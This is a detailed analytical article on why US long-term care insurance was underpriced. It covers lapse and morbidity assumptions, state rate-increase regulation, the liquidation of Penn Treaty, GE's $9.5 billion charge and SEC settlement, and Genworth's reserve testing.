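| Year of pricing | Chance of needing a rate increase | Average increase when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 40% | 34% |
| 2007 | 30% | 18% |
| 2014 | 10% | 10% |

Each draw applies to the whole industry, so a 40% chance means that widespread increases affect every company in 40% of the simulated futures. Eaton compares it to a 40% chance of rain, which falls on all the houses in a neighborhood. He considers 40% very high, because an insurer with no safety margin would have only a 50% chance.

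### How far to trust the 10%

These results depend almost entirely on the safety margin and the width of the claims curve. For 2014, the margin of 11.3% is about 1.26 times the curve's standard deviation of 9%, which on a bell curve gives about a 10% chance of an increase. The same calculation gives 43% for 2000 and 33% for 2007, close to the full model's results. The 2014 forecast therefore depends mostly on whether 9% is the right width. If the true figure were 18%, the chance of an increase would be a little over a quarter.

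Eaton acknowledges that setting the widths took "significant actuarial judgment", and the Project's own numbers suggest that the earlier curves were too narrow. The insurers' estimate of claim costs rose by 32% between 2007 and 2014, which is twice the standard deviation that the model gives for 2007. A bell curve of that width puts the chance of so large a miss at about 2.5%. On these figures, a policy priced in 2007 already needed a premium about 23% higher by 2014, even after using up its safety margin. (Insurers may have raised their estimates partly out of caution, and then the true shortfall is smaller.)

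The lapse curve for 2000 has a similar problem. It is centered on 2.8% with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so the later rate of about 1.5% is more than three standard deviations below the center. An actuary who trusted the curve in 2000 would have considered that rate practically impossible. The modelers applied the same judgments to 2014.

However, unexpectedly low lapse rates can't hurt insurers nearly as much again. If nobody ever lapsed, the premium in the worked example would have to be 60% higher than one priced at a 2.8% lapse rate, but only 12% higher than one priced at 0.7%. This is the best reason to expect newer policies to do better, and it doesn't depend on the width of any curve.

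Setting interest at zero is harder to defend. The modelers did so because insurers don't usually cite poor investment returns to justify rate increases. Yet Cohen and colleagues found that low interest rates, together with low lapses, had forced almost all companies to ask for increases. In their pricing model, an insurer that earns 5.5% instead of an assumed 6.5% needs a premium 5% to 10% higher to keep its profit margin. Leaving interest out favors the policies of 2000 and 2007 most. Insurers assumed a return of only 4.6% for the 2014 policies, so they had some chance of earning more than that.

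Eaton acknowledges that a lasting shift in health or behavior would invalidate the model. Over several decades, he writes, the normal distribution is "inappropriate for forecasting what is really going to happen". An effective treatment for Alzheimer's disease, for example, would push claims below anything the model allows. He presents the results as a way to compare the three years on equal terms. The American Academy of Actuaries repeated them for the same purpose, reporting that policies from 2014 carried a quarter of the risk of those from 2000, barring lasting shifts of that kind. Jesse Slome, who heads a trade association for the product, was less careful, saying that new policies had "almost zero chance of having a rate increase" (InvestmentNews, *States try to beat back rate increases on long-term-care policies*, 2018).

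It is too early to grade the forecast. The typical buyer of an individual policy in 2014 was about 58, and so only about 70 in 2026, with most of the likely claims still ahead. The nearest evidence comes from slightly older policies. In November 2025 the Iowa Insurance Division listed a 51.7% increase on policies John Hancock sold between 2012 and 2014. It also listed a 35.5% increase over two years on a Genworth policy, and Genworth certified that it expects no further increases on that policy. John Hancock's increase is about five times the average the model predicted for 2014 policies if things went wrong, and almost three times the average it predicted for 2007 policies. One product can't refute an industry-wide forecast, and a list of increases omits every policy whose price stayed the same. But John Hancock was one of the most experienced companies in the market and had 20 years of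 lapse data.

### The rate stability rules

State regulators had already tried to prevent such increases. In 2000 the NAIC, the regulators' association, rewrote its model regulation for long-term care insurance. The new version stopped testing initial prices against a 60% minimum loss ratio, which had left little room for a safety margin. Instead, an actuary had to certify that the premium would be enough even under "moderately adverse" conditions.

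The regulators also made later increases less profitable. In Maine, for example, an insurer that raises the price of a policy issued since October 2004 must spend at least 85% of future premiums on benefits, according to the Maine Bureau of Insurance (2017). Mary Beth Senkewicz, a former Florida insurance official, told the US Senate in 2009 that this gave companies a strong reason not to underprice their policies to win customers.

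More than a decade of large rate increases followed, and Eaton concedes that some readers may smirk at the name "rate stabilization". One reason for the increases is that the rule covered only policies sold after a state adopted it, which took states five to ten years. Annual sales of individual policies peaked at about 754,000 in 2002 and had halved by 2004. Florida adopted the rule in 2003 and Maine's version took effect in 2004, so people in both states who bought during the boom years were not covered, and their policies still carried the assumptions of the 1990s.

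The required margin was also small compared with the errors. Eaton reports that the rule effectively forced insurers to add a margin of 5% to 10%. In the worked example, an insurer that assumes a lapse rate of 2.8% and gets 1.5% needs a premium 25% higher. An honest actuary could still have signed the certificate, because "moderately adverse" meant somewhat worse than the assumptions then in use, which were themselves too optimistic.

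There is some evidence that the rule helped. By 2018, 41 states had adopted it, and premiums on policies under it had risen by an average of 31% since 2001, compared with 55% for other policies, according to InvestmentNews, which used figures from an agency that sells this insurance. A 31% increase is still large under a rule meant to keep prices steady. The comparison also probably overstates the rule's effect, because the newer policies had had less time to run into trouble and insurers had improved their assumptions in the meantime.

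In June 2014 the NAIC revised the model again and set a minimum margin of 10%. It also barred insurers from using past claims above the expected level to meet the loss ratio test for an increase, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Considerations for Treatment of Past Losses in Rate Increase Requests* (2018). This restriction protects customers from paying for an insurer's old mistakes, and it gives the insurer a reason to ask for an increase early, since it can't use those excess claims to justify one later. The Academy warned that regulators could do serious damage if they limited increases so tightly that insurers could not pay future claims.

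As with the rule of 2000, states could delay adopting the revision, and Maine had not adopted it by 2017. Illinois's regulation requires an actuary to certify every year that premiums are still sufficient, but only for policies issued since July 2018. Yearly certification could in principle catch an error within a few years of the first sale, but the actuary still has to decide when the data are strong enough to reject the original forecast.

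### Insurers leave

Cohen and colleagues report that 102 companies sold long-term care insurance in 2002 and that most of them had stopped by 2009. CNA and Conseco left the market in 2003, Penn Treaty (which later failed) in 2008, MetLife in 2010 and Prudential in 2012. By 2018, about a dozen sellers remained. The industry sold fewer than 70,000 traditional policies in 2017, about a tenth of what it had sold 20 years earlier.

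Cohen and colleagues asked executives at 26 insurers that had left all or part of the market for all their reasons. Eighteen said the product had missed its profit targets, 16 were worried about getting rate increases approved, and 14 complained that regulators and rating agencies made them hold too much capital. When the executives had to choose one main reason, capital requirements were the most common answer, at 23%. The executives were explaining their companies' withdrawal, in some cases years after the events, and a company that blames regulators for refusing rate increases is also admitting that it needed them.

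Almost half of the executives said they had judged their first five years mainly by whether they met sales targets, and fewer than a quarter had looked mainly at profits or at whether the pricing assumptions were holding up. This was partly sensible, because profits on such policies take years to appear, but sales figures don't show whether lapses are low. Half of the executives also said that their companies had missed their pricing or profit goals in that period. Most companies took much longer than five years to leave the market, though once they seriously considered leaving, they usually decided within a year.

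An insurer that stops selling long-term care policies still has to pay claims on its old ones, often for decades. It has less to lose by asking for a rate increase, because it no longer has new customers to scare away. Its existing customers can't easily switch, because another insurer would charge them for their current age and might reject them for their health. Milliman's *Long-Term Care Rate Increase Survey* (2016) covered 26 insurers with about three quarters of the industry's premiums. More than 90% of them had tried to raise prices on existing customers, and half of those had imposed an average increase of 40% or more.

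### Rate increases in 2025 and 2026

These increases are continuing. *Senior New Yorker fighting back against insurance industry amid steep premium hikes* (ABC7 New York, June 2026) describes Joel Packer, an 83-year-old whose premium is rising almost 100% over four years. In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Brighthouse Financial had given a Michigan couple, Lon and Mary Jo Cooke, a choice between a 92% increase and reduced benefits. With the increase, they would pay a combined $10,826 a year in 2029, according to *US retirees face rising care insurance bills* (2026), a summary by the news agency IANS. That implies they currently pay roughly $5,600 a year.

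Regulators mostly attribute the increases to the age of the policies. According to the NAIC (2024), insurers priced the older ones before they had enough experience, underestimated how many people would need care and for how long, and expected far more customers to lapse than did. It adds that decades of data have made increases on newer policies "far less likely" and smaller. This explanation fits policies sold around 1990 reasonably well. It fits those from the late 1990s less well, because insurers could see by then that customers were keeping their policies, and it doesn't fit the John Hancock policies from 2012 to 2014 at all.

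Regulators now review premium increases more consistently. In 2022 the NAIC adopted a framework in which states review a request together, so that customers in strict states no longer pay less at the expense of those in lenient ones. The John Hancock increase in Iowa went through this joint review. Regulators still have limited room to refuse an increase that an insurer can justify. Washington state's insurance commissioner tells consumers that if an increase has a good reason and complies with state law, "we can't deny it".

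The commissioner's office suggests ways to keep the premium down, such as a lower daily benefit, fewer years of coverage or a longer wait before benefits begin. Some customers can also stop paying and keep a small benefit. Trapnell asked lawmakers in 1989 to give that right to everyone who dropped a policy.

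## Penn Treaty, the insurer that failed

Most insurers that underpriced long-term care insurance had other business to help pay for the mistake. But Penn Treaty, a Pennsylvania company that had sold the insurance since 1972, got nearly 98% of its premiums from long-term care policies in 2008, when it was the tenth-largest seller. Its competitors and many of its own customers eventually had to cover its losses.

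### Cheap policies and loyal customers

Penn Treaty sold its most damaging policies between 1996 and 2001. Judge Leavitt (2012) explained in *Consedine v. Penn Treaty Network America Insurance* that most insurers were then switching to tax-deductible policies that paid only when customers had severe cognitive impairment or could not manage basic tasks, such as bathing and dressing. Penn Treaty mostly kept selling an older type that also paid when the customer's own doctor considered care medically necessary. Some had no limit on how long benefits could last. One version, sold only in those years, accounted for 27% of what the company paid in claims in 2009.

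The low price also made the lapse forecast inaccurate. Even after rate increases, customers could not buy similar coverage elsewhere for the same money, so they kept their policies. An insurer that sets a low price because it expects many lapses may therefore cause fewer of them.

By June 2000 Penn Treaty's rate increases were on the front page of The Wall Street Journal, along with those of another insurer, Conseco. Glenn Daily quotes the article in *Lapse-supported pricing*. Both companies denied that they had deliberately set prices too low to win customers. They said they had expected many people to drop out early, but 85% to 95% renewed each year. Since that still means 5% to 15% left each year, both companies must have counted on a great many departures.

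At the end of 2000, Penn Treaty's capital was below the level at which Pennsylvania makes an insurer submit a rescue plan. The company stopped selling for six months, added $208 million to its reserves over two years, and paid a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) to take on the risk of its old policies. Its pricing also improved. Leavitt found that the policies it sold from 2002 onward were profitable, including many for people with chronic illnesses whom other insurers turned away. But these newer policies made up only about 15% of the main company's policies.

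For the old policies, Penn Treaty asked state regulators to approve rate increases in four rounds.

| Round | Average increase requested | Share of the requested total that states approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34% | 92% |
| 2003 | 16% | 80% |
| 2005 | 23% | 66% |
| 2006 | 37% | 54% |

Regulators seem to have lost patience, but the share also fell because of which states the company asked. The 2005 round went only to states that had refused all or part of the 2003 request, and the 2006 round included any states that had refused in 2005.

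### The reinsurer and the court

By then, Penn Treaty's reinsurer was Imagine, an offshore company. Pennsylvania let Penn Treaty subtract the reinsured claims from its liabilities only if Imagine set aside collateral to pay them. In August 2008 Imagine argued that it no longer had to provide the collateral because states had not approved the rate increases. The Chicago Fed describes this as Imagine in effect ending the reinsurance agreement, though formally Penn Treaty took the underpriced policies back onto its own books after a settlement.

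In January 2009 a Pennsylvania court, with Penn Treaty's consent, ordered the company into rehabilitation, a process in which the state's insurance commissioner runs a failing insurer and tries to repair it. Penn Treaty's cash flow showed no sign of an emergency. At the end of 2009 it was collecting premiums at a rate of about $247 million a year, and it had paid $214.5 million in claims that year.

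The trouble was in the forecast. In April 2009 the consulting firm Milliman estimated that Penn Treaty's future claims would cost $2.6 billion in today's money. By July 2010 its estimate was $4.1 billion. Claims had risen, but Milliman had also changed its assumptions:

- It had expected customers' health at any given age to improve by 2.5% a year. It cut this to 1.5% for ten years and 1% after that, which explained about 30% of the increase.
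- It lowered the expected return on new investments from 7.54% to 5.74%.
- It dropped the savings it had expected from a brain-training program for customers, which the commissioner's office had canceled.
- It assumed that claims by very old customers would cost far more.

Karl Volkmar, an actuary working for Penn Treaty's owners, calculated that Milliman had raised its projection of claims by $1.7 billion on the basis of $63 million of extra claims over 42 months. Customers who had held their policies for more than 16 years accounted for 71% of the projected cost, and Milliman had little data on them. One of Milliman's actuaries testified that it might take another ten years to find out whether the firm's optimistic or pessimistic projection was right.

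In October 2009 the commissioner asked the court to let him liquidate the company, which would end its policies and pass its customers to state guaranty funds. Leavitt heard 30 days of testimony and refused in May 2012. She thought Milliman had changed its forecast too much and too quickly on thin data. In one version, Milliman had calculated its new rate of health improvement by taking the square root of the old one, a method none of the actuaries had seen. She found that Penn Treaty could pay its claims for many years, and she preferred Volkmar's forecasts of a shortfall under $1 billion to Milliman's of more than $2 billion. She also believed a doctor who testified that effective treatments or prevention for Alzheimer's disease would arrive within five years, but none did.

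Volkmar's forecast depended on rate increases that compounded to more than 300%, for example 11% every year for 14 years. Milliman had calculated that the main company needed 280% if it got the whole increase at once. The two sides therefore roughly agreed on how much more customers would have to pay. Leavitt thought states might accept such increases as part of a court-approved plan, but the commissioner thought they would not.

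The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, in *In Re: Penn Treaty Network America Insurance Company* (2015), let the rehabilitation continue, though it said that Leavitt should have deferred more to the commissioner. In July 2016 a new commissioner asked again for liquidation. This time Penn Treaty's board consented unanimously, according to the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *Order of Liquidation* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge OKs liquidation of Lehigh Valley insurance company, Penn Treaty American* reported that nobody objected. The Commonwealth Court ordered the liquidation on March 1, 2017.

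### More debt with fewer customers

| | 2008 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $1.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Liabilities | $1.3 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Policyholders | 117,000 | 76,000 |
| Liabilities per policyholder | $11,000 | $59,000 |

The first three rows come from the Chicago Fed. (Leavitt counted about 142,000 policyholders at the end of 2008, which would make the increase per person even steeper.)

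An insurer can lose a third of its customers and still end up owing more than three times as much. Its reserve already assumes that some customers will die or let their policies lapse, so the insurer gains nothing when they leave on schedule. The customers who remain are older and closer to needing care, and they have fewer premiums left to pay. Each year also brings the claims closer, which raises their present value.

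These effects matter less than the changes to the forecast. Milliman's figures imply that the company already had liabilities of about $3.2 billion at the end of 2009, so more than half of the increase came from recognizing claims it had underestimated. The forecast also counted future rate increases as income, and each one that regulators refused or the company never requested widened the gap.

The final figures suggest that Milliman's pessimism was justified, even if its methods were not. Interest alone would have increased its estimated shortfall of about $2.2 billion at the end of 2009 to $3.3 billion by the end of 2016. The Insurance Department's estimate for 2016 was $4 billion. Some of the difference was the cost of delaying liquidation. The department had wanted to liquidate the company since 2009, but the company's own board also accepted the outcome.

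### Who paid

Rescuing the company would have required raising premiums by more than 300% on average, according to the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *PA Insurance Commissioner Announces Court Approval of Liquidation of Penn Treaty*. The department said that this would severely harm customers and that state regulators would not allow it. A 300% increase would have raised the average annual premium on an old policy from about $2,200 in 2011 to about $8,800. The main company's customers were 77 years old on average, according to the commissioner. Many would have dropped their policies, and the healthiest might have left first.

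The state guaranty funds took over from Penn Treaty. Each state has a fund that protects customers when a court liquidates an insurer, and it collects the money afterward from surviving insurers. The Chicago Fed put the cost to these insurers at $2.3 billion, the second-largest in the history of the funds. NOLHGA, the funds' national organization, expected to pay almost $3 billion over several decades. Health insurers had to contribute even if they had never sold long-term care insurance. Some of them went to court to slow the liquidation, as did agents, who kept receiving commissions as long as the company stayed open. Leavitt wrote that taxpayers would ultimately reimburse the funds.

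Customers also bore losses, because the funds cap what each person can receive. The usual limit is $300,000, which bought about four years in a shared nursing home room at 2010 prices. New Jersey had no limit, while South Dakota's was $100,000 until the state tripled it during the rehabilitation. About half of Penn Treaty's customers were likely to have claims above their cap. They still had to pay premiums to keep the reduced coverage.

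### Fifty states, one policy

An insurer that wants to raise the price of a policy must ask every state where it sold it. Regulators usually check the request against the 60% minimum loss ratio, which they can calculate in different ways. A state can count the premiums that customers actually paid, pretend that customers had always paid today's premium, or, as Maine does, pretend that they had paid the increased premium from the start. Counting more premium makes benefits look like a smaller share of it, so the insurer may raise the price less. Milliman calculated the largest increase that Penn Treaty's main company could justify under each method in 2010, and the answers were 364%, 276% and 58%. (It used a later set of forecasts for the last.)

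States also differ in how they limit premium increases. Florida, where 13% of the customers with old policies lived, limits increases by companies that no longer sell new policies. Some states apply unwritten limits that actuaries call "desk drawer" rules. South Dakota and Virginia approved Penn Treaty's requests fairly readily, while Pennsylvania once granted 15% when the company asked for 50%. Leavitt concluded that customers in South Dakota were subsidizing customers in Pennsylvania.

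Rate decisions can also take years. ICLE, a think tank that criticizes California's regulation of the market, found that long-term care rate filings there took an average of 905 days. Its sample was small, with only 43 substantive filings of all kinds.

Politics explains part of the unevenness. Voters elect the insurance commissioner in 12 states, and in most others the governor appoints one. Liu and Liu (2024), in *The Effect of Political Frictions on the Pricing and Supply of Insurance*, compared requests that the same insurer made for the same policy at the same time in different states, so the insurer's own forecasts can't explain the different answers. Regulators were 13% more likely to approve a request after an election year, and they granted 4% more of the amount requested. Republican regulators also approved increases more often.

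An earlier draft by Liu and Liu (2020), *The Effect of Political Frictions on Long-term Care Insurance*, used requests for rate increases from 2007 to 2017 and found that commissioners who had won by wide margins paid less attention to the election calendar. This supports the idea that commissioners refuse increases because they fear losing votes. Still, a 4% difference in the amount granted is far too small to explain why one state approves a request in full while another grants less than a third of it. Differences in the states' rules and methods probably matter more. The draft also cites a survey in which insurers attributed 84% of rejections to political caps or other reasons unrelated to the actuarial evidence, but insurers have an interest in describing refusals that way.

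Liu and Liu found that regulators who resisted rate increases left insurers with persistently lower cash reserves and made them more likely to leave the market. Genworth, one of the largest sellers, stopped selling in Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Vermont.

### Protecting elderly customers

Regulators had good reasons to refuse rate increases. Customers in their late seventies on fixed incomes could not switch insurers and had expected their premiums to stay level. Joseph DiMemmo, the Pennsylvania official who oversaw the rehabilitation, stopped requesting increases in August 2009, and colleagues testified that he thought it unfair to make customers pay for the rescue. His office also declined to collect increases that Alaska and Nevada had already approved. The guaranty funds there paid at most $100,000, so customers might have paid more for benefits they would never receive.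 Forgoing increases makes sense if the insurer is certain to fail, but it also makes failure more likely. Neither side disputed that stopping the requests cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

Leavitt blamed regulators for much of the earlier damage too, but the company's figures only partly support her. If states had granted the 2006 requests in full, premiums on the old policies would have been roughly 14% higher, bringing in a little over $30 million more a year. That would have helped, but the company needed premiums almost four times as high. It asked for too little because its forecasts were still too optimistic, so full approval would not have saved it.

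The delay after 2009 mainly shifted money between customers. People who needed care during the rehabilitation generally received their full benefits while paying low premiums, and the company's assets fell by half. People who were still healthy in 2017 got capped coverage. Leavitt had argued that customers had nothing to lose by waiting, because the caps would be the same or higher later. This was true for those whose claims fell below the cap. For the others, the company had already spent money that might have covered part of their claims above the cap, although Leavitt doubted that they had a legal right to it.

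Regulators have since looked for a compromise. Their joint reviews grew from a comparison of Minnesota's and Texas's methods and from a national task force set up in 2019 (Society of Actuaries, 2026). Their working group later chose Minnesota's method, which includes a way to share the cost of large increases (InsuranceNewsNet, *'We could analyze this forever'*). They have also considered smaller increases for very old, long-standing policyholders (InsuranceNewsNet, *Regulators debate who would pay and how much in LTC rate review*). An insurer with other profits can absorb part of the cost, but at Penn Treaty, any premium that one customer did not pay had to come from another customer's benefits or from the guaranty funds.

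## General Electric's rising claims and falling cost forecasts

Unlike Penn Treaty, General Electric (GE) had other businesses, such as jet engines and power turbines, that could absorb losses on long-term care insurance. But it kept those losses out of its accounts for years. In 2015 and 2016, claims on old long-term care policies exceeded its insurance unit's forecasts, and the unit responded by lowering its forecast of what later claims would cost. In January 2018, GE announced a $9.5 billion charge.

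### Policies GE couldn't sell

GE bought a series of insurers in the 1980s and 1990s and later decided to leave the industry. It took Genworth public in 2004 and sold a big reinsurer in 2006. GE (2019) told investors on a March call that these two exits removed nearly $130 billion of insurance assets.

The insurance that remained was mostly reinsurance of other companies' policies. GE could not have sold the long-term care policies without losing billions of dollars, according to a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order quoted by ThinkAdvisor. InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Insurers With LTCi Blocks Draw Distinctions With GE* that some of the risk came from Genworth, which had reinsured policies with a GE company called UFLIC.

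At the end of 2018, GE's unit covered about 342,000 people. In the larger of its two companies, the average customer was 75, and 70% of the policies would pay benefits for life. People typically claim between 82 and 84, so the most expensive years were still ahead. The smaller company, UFLIC, had customers aged 82 on average, which gave GE some idea of what to expect, though only 35% of its policies paid for life. GE also depended on more than 200 other insurers for its data and had to work through them to get rate increases.

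### Fixed assumptions and the yearly test

American insurers keep one set of accounts for investors and another for state regulators. Under the investor rules then in force, an insurer chose its assumptions when it issued a policy and kept using them to calculate the reserve, a practice actuaries called lock-in. If claims exceeded the forecast one year, the insurer reported the extra cost that year but did not change its forecast for later years, as the Society of Actuaries' *Recoverability/Loss Recognition* explains. The rule made it harder for insurers to manipulate their reported profits by revising their forecasts every year.

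The exception was loss recognition testing. Every year the insurer reforecast all its future claims and premiums with current assumptions. If the reserve and future premiums were enough to pay the claims, the insurer passed and kept the original assumptions in its accounts. If not, it had to report the whole deficit as a loss immediately and lock in the new assumptions until the next deficit.

An insurer therefore used an old set of assumptions to calculate its reported profits and a current set only for the test. Its reported profits did not show how much it had passed by.

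Ryan Zanin was chief risk officer of GE's finance arm, GE Capital, when GE announced the charge. He said GE had not reassessed its assumptions until 2017, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2018). He said GE had to leave the existing assumptions in place because it had passed the test in earlier years. That was true of the locked assumptions, but the SEC found that the unit had passed by changing the current ones.

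### Three years of tests

In 2015 claims came in higher than expected. The unit's leaders were under pressure to avoid a loss, so they changed the testing process and lowered their forecast of future claim costs, according to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo's summary of the SEC's order. Among other changes, they raised their assumption for morbidity improvement, which is how much less care future policyholders will need at a given age than today's. They attributed the improvement to unspecified future medical advances. With the new assumptions, the test showed no loss.

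In 2016 claims got worse. One actuary questioned whether the assumptions could be supported, and the unit did not follow up. In August the test showed a deficit of $178 million. The executives then introduced a method they called the "rollforward", which changed the valuation date for some of the assumptions and turned the deficit into a surplus of $86 million. They said this gave a "more current" estimate. But the rollforward took data and assumptions from the end of 2015 and projected them forward nine months, without using the claims data that had arrived during 2016.

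GE's internal auditors reported that the rollforward lacked formal oversight and approval, and that the company had not properly documented its reasons for the change. GE's executives did not learn until the second quarter of 2017 that the unit's forecasts had become more optimistic while claims were running high.

The $264 million swing was small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. By GE's own 2019 figures, lowering the assumed investment return by a quarter of a percentage point would have changed the reserves by about $1 billion, and assuming no morbidity improvement would have cost $3.7 billion. At those rates, a change of about 0.07 points in the investment return, or 0.09 points in the yearly improvement, would have turned the 2016 deficit into the surplus. The result of the test depended on the judgment of people who wanted to pass it, because no insurer has claims data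 good enough to choose between assumptions that close together.

In 2017 an actuarial analysis indicated that the unit might need much larger reserves, and in July GE announced a review. The reviewers rebuilt the forecast of claim costs, which led to the $9.5 billion charge, or $6.2 billion after tax. GE (2018) also expected to put about $15 billion into its insurance companies over seven years, a larger amount because insurance regulators require more cautious assumptions than the rules for financial reports to investors do.

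The charge was more than 50 times the $178 million deficit that the rollforward had removed 17 months earlier. Reporting that deficit in 2016 would have cost GE little, but investors would have learned that the policies had failed the test. In 2019, UBS analyst John Nadel told GE's managers that, according to the insurers he followed, a problem of that relative size could not arise in a single year. The managers on the call had all joined recently and declined to discuss what had happened before.

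### What the settlement covered

GE settled with the SEC in December 2020 and paid a $200 million penalty, without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The money went into a fund for harmed investors, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of General Electric Company* (2022). The SEC found that GE had not told investors about rising claims and the uncertainty in its forecasts, and that its controls over accounting and disclosure were inadequate. It did not allege that GE had misstated its accounts, and GE did not have to correct them. The order does not settle whether GE's 2015 and 2016 assumptions broke any accounting rule.

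The penalty also covered GE's power business, so the share that was for insurance is unknown. GE Power serviced customers' turbines under contracts that often ran for 15 to 30 years, and its reported profit rose immediately whenever it lowered its estimate of what a contract would eventually cost. According to Cooley PubCo, such revisions produced 29% of the division's profit in 2016 and 45% in the first three quarters of 2017. GE did not explain this to investors at the time. The insurance and power businesses were both improving their current results by forecasting lower costs far in the future. GE's share price fell almost 75% in 2017 and 2018 as the company disclosed the problems in both, according to the SEC's *General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations* (2020).

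### How a distant assumption absorbs bad news

Morbidity improvement is much harder to check than a lapse rate. Suppose that, ten years into the earlier worked example, new evidence suggests each buyer still covered after 25 years will cost $44,000, 10% more than the $40,000 forecast. If the actuary also assumes that the need for care will fall by an extra 0.63% a year, 15 years of improvement bring the forecast back to $40,000 and the deficit disappears.

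The next year's claims can hardly show that the new assumption is wrong. It lowers the forecast for that year by only 0.63%, and an insurer with 10,000 claims a year will see the number vary by about 1% by chance. After five years the predicted difference is about 3%, which the insurer might detect if its customers, their policies and the kinds of care available had not changed, but by then it may have raised the assumption again.

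Hiding bad news this way gets harder as the claims approach. With five years left, the actuary has to assume an extra improvement of 1.9% a year to cancel the same 10% increase, and with one year left, 9.1%. At some point nobody will sign off on the figure, and the insurer has to report the accumulated error at once.

### The case for assuming some improvement

An insurer can still have good reasons to assume that people will need less care. The strongest evidence comes from a national survey of older Americans between 1984 and 2004. Stallard and Yashin (2016) used it in *Long Term Care Morbidity Improvement Study* to estimate trends in cognitive impairment and in people's ability to manage basic daily activities. A related paper, *Compression of Morbidity and Mortality*, reported an "unexpectedly large" compression of morbidity over the same years, meaning that people were disabled for a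 smaller part of their lives. But Stallard and Yashin's estimates are for people without long-term care insurance, and the survey data ended 11 years before GE's unit raised its assumption.

Evidence about insured people is more limited. David Benz's *Searching for Morbidity Improvement in the SOA Experience Database* (2017) found that claim rates generally fell the longer people had held their policies. Insurers observe long-held policies in later calendar years, so he thought this pattern might indicate that morbidity was improving. The pattern might also reflect differences between early and late buyers.

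GE's new managers made the better argument that an improvement rate means little without the claim costs it applies to. An insurer that starts from high costs and assumes 1.25% improvement may be more cautious than one that starts from low costs and assumes none. GE had re-estimated its starting costs in 2017, and the 2018 claims supported the new estimates. The managers also showed that customers of the larger company were claiming less and less often relative to the forecast. This evidence is weaker because the average customer there was still too young to claim. Tim Kneeland, the unit's chief executive, also confirmed that the comparison would have looked quite different against the old forecast.

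Even if people claim less often at each age, they may stay on claim longer. Analysts at the investment bank KBW noted that longer lives were lengthening claims and that policyholders lived longer in assisted living than in nursing homes, according to Intelligent Insurer (2018). They called the assumption of future improvement, which many insurers made, highly uncertain. John Inch, an analyst at Gordon Haskett, said he had talked to actuaries who thought even assuming no improvement might be too optimistic.

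For 2018, GE cut the improvement rate in its investor accounts from 1.6% to 1.25% a year and applied the rate over a shorter period. It used lower figures for regulators.

| GE's assumptions at the end of 2018 | Investor accounts | Regulatory accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Morbidity improvement, larger company | 1.25% a year for 12 to 20 years | 0.75% a year for 12 to 15 years |
| Morbidity improvement, smaller company | 1.25% a year for 12 to 20 years | 0.45% a year for 10 years |
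| Discount rate | 6.04% | 4.4% (larger), 4.9% (smaller) |
| Extra cost if there is no improvement | $3.7 billion | $1.8 billion |

If the expected cost of care at a given age falls 1.25% a year, it will be 14% to 22% lower after 12 to 20 years. *Will $14.5 billion plug GE's long-term care insurance hole?*, a news report, gave an estimate that GE would need another $12 billion if it dropped the assumption of falling costs and changed other favorable assumptions as some rivals had.

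The cut for 2018 added $1.2 billion to the reserves in the investor accounts. But GE also raised its discount rate from 5.67% to 6.04%, which reduced the reserves by $1.9 billion, and after some smaller changes the net charge was $82 million. GE called the changes "largely offsetting" in its slides. When Steve Tusa of JPMorgan asked how they could have canceled out so neatly, Bob Deutsch, who ran the unit, said that the investment team had finished its work before the actuaries began theirs. His explanation is plausible, and GE did plan to buy assets with higher returns. But those assets were riskier, and most of the extra return would come years later, so GE had replaced some of its optimism about health with optimism about investments.

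### Genworth

Genworth's claims also cost more than it had forecast, and it disclosed much more about its response. After claims jumped in the second quarter of 2014, Genworth (2014) began a review but maintained that its existing assumptions were the "most reliable best estimate". The review showed that people were staying on claim longer and using more of their benefits. That autumn Genworth added $604 million to its reserves for people already claiming. It made no change in 2015 and added another $460 million in 2016. Both times it lowered its estimate of how quickly claims would end because it had more data on long claims, according to its actuarial filing in Virginia.

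Lock-in did not protect Genworth from these losses, because insurers included any change in the expected cost of existing claims in that year's profit. For people who had not yet claimed, Genworth used the same kind of loss recognition test as GE. In 2014 its new claims assumptions cut the margin in that test by about $5.4 billion. Genworth also began to count premium increases that it expected to request in future, which added about $4.9 billion, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year. It had previously counted only increases it had already filed.

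| Loss recognition test at year end | Reported margin | Part from expected future premium increases | Margin without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $2.3 billion | $4.9 billion | –$2.6 billion |
| 2015 | $2.5 to $3.0 billion | $6.0 billion | –$3.5 to –$3.0 billion |
| 2016 | $0.8 to $1.3 billion | $7.3 billion | –$6.5 to –$6.0 billion |

The last column is calculated by subtraction from Genworth's figures. The table leaves out a block of policies that Genworth had bought from another insurer and tested separately. That block failed its test by $716 million in 2014, and Genworth recorded the loss.

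Without the expected premium increases, Genworth's main block would have failed the test every year. This looks similar to what GE's unit did, since an assumption about the future again offset the bad news about claims. But investors could see the size of Genworth's offset and how sensitive the result was to it. For 2016, Genworth disclosed that a 10% shortfall in the expected increases would have cost $730 million, and that claims 5% above forecast would have cost $2.3 billion, more than the whole margin. Genworth could also check its assumption within a few years, because state regulators rule on each request for a premium increase. In 2015, the increases they had already approved brought in $96 million in extra premiums.

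In explaining these tests, Genworth gave no rate of morbidity improvement to compare with GE's 1.25%. It attributed the changes mainly to how long claims last and how much of their benefits people use. Genworth could measure both from claims already made, but it still had to keep revising its forecasts. In late 2023, in its first yearly review under a new accounting standard that ended fixed assumptions, it lost another $227 million on life and long-term care insurance, according to S&P Global.

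## Public long-term care programs without shareholders

GE's insurance managers were under pressure to avoid reporting a loss, and other insurers competed for sales with low prices. If these pressures caused the mispricing, a plan without shareholders should have done better. But the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the United States, ran such a plan and had to raise premiums by more than many private insurers did.

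### CalPERS

CalPERS began selling long-term care insurance in 1995 and soon learned that its prices were far too low, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *CalPERS Approves 77% Increase For Long-Term Care Insurance Plans*. Taxpayers did not back the plan as they do CalPERS pensions, so premiums and the returns from investing them had to pay every claim.

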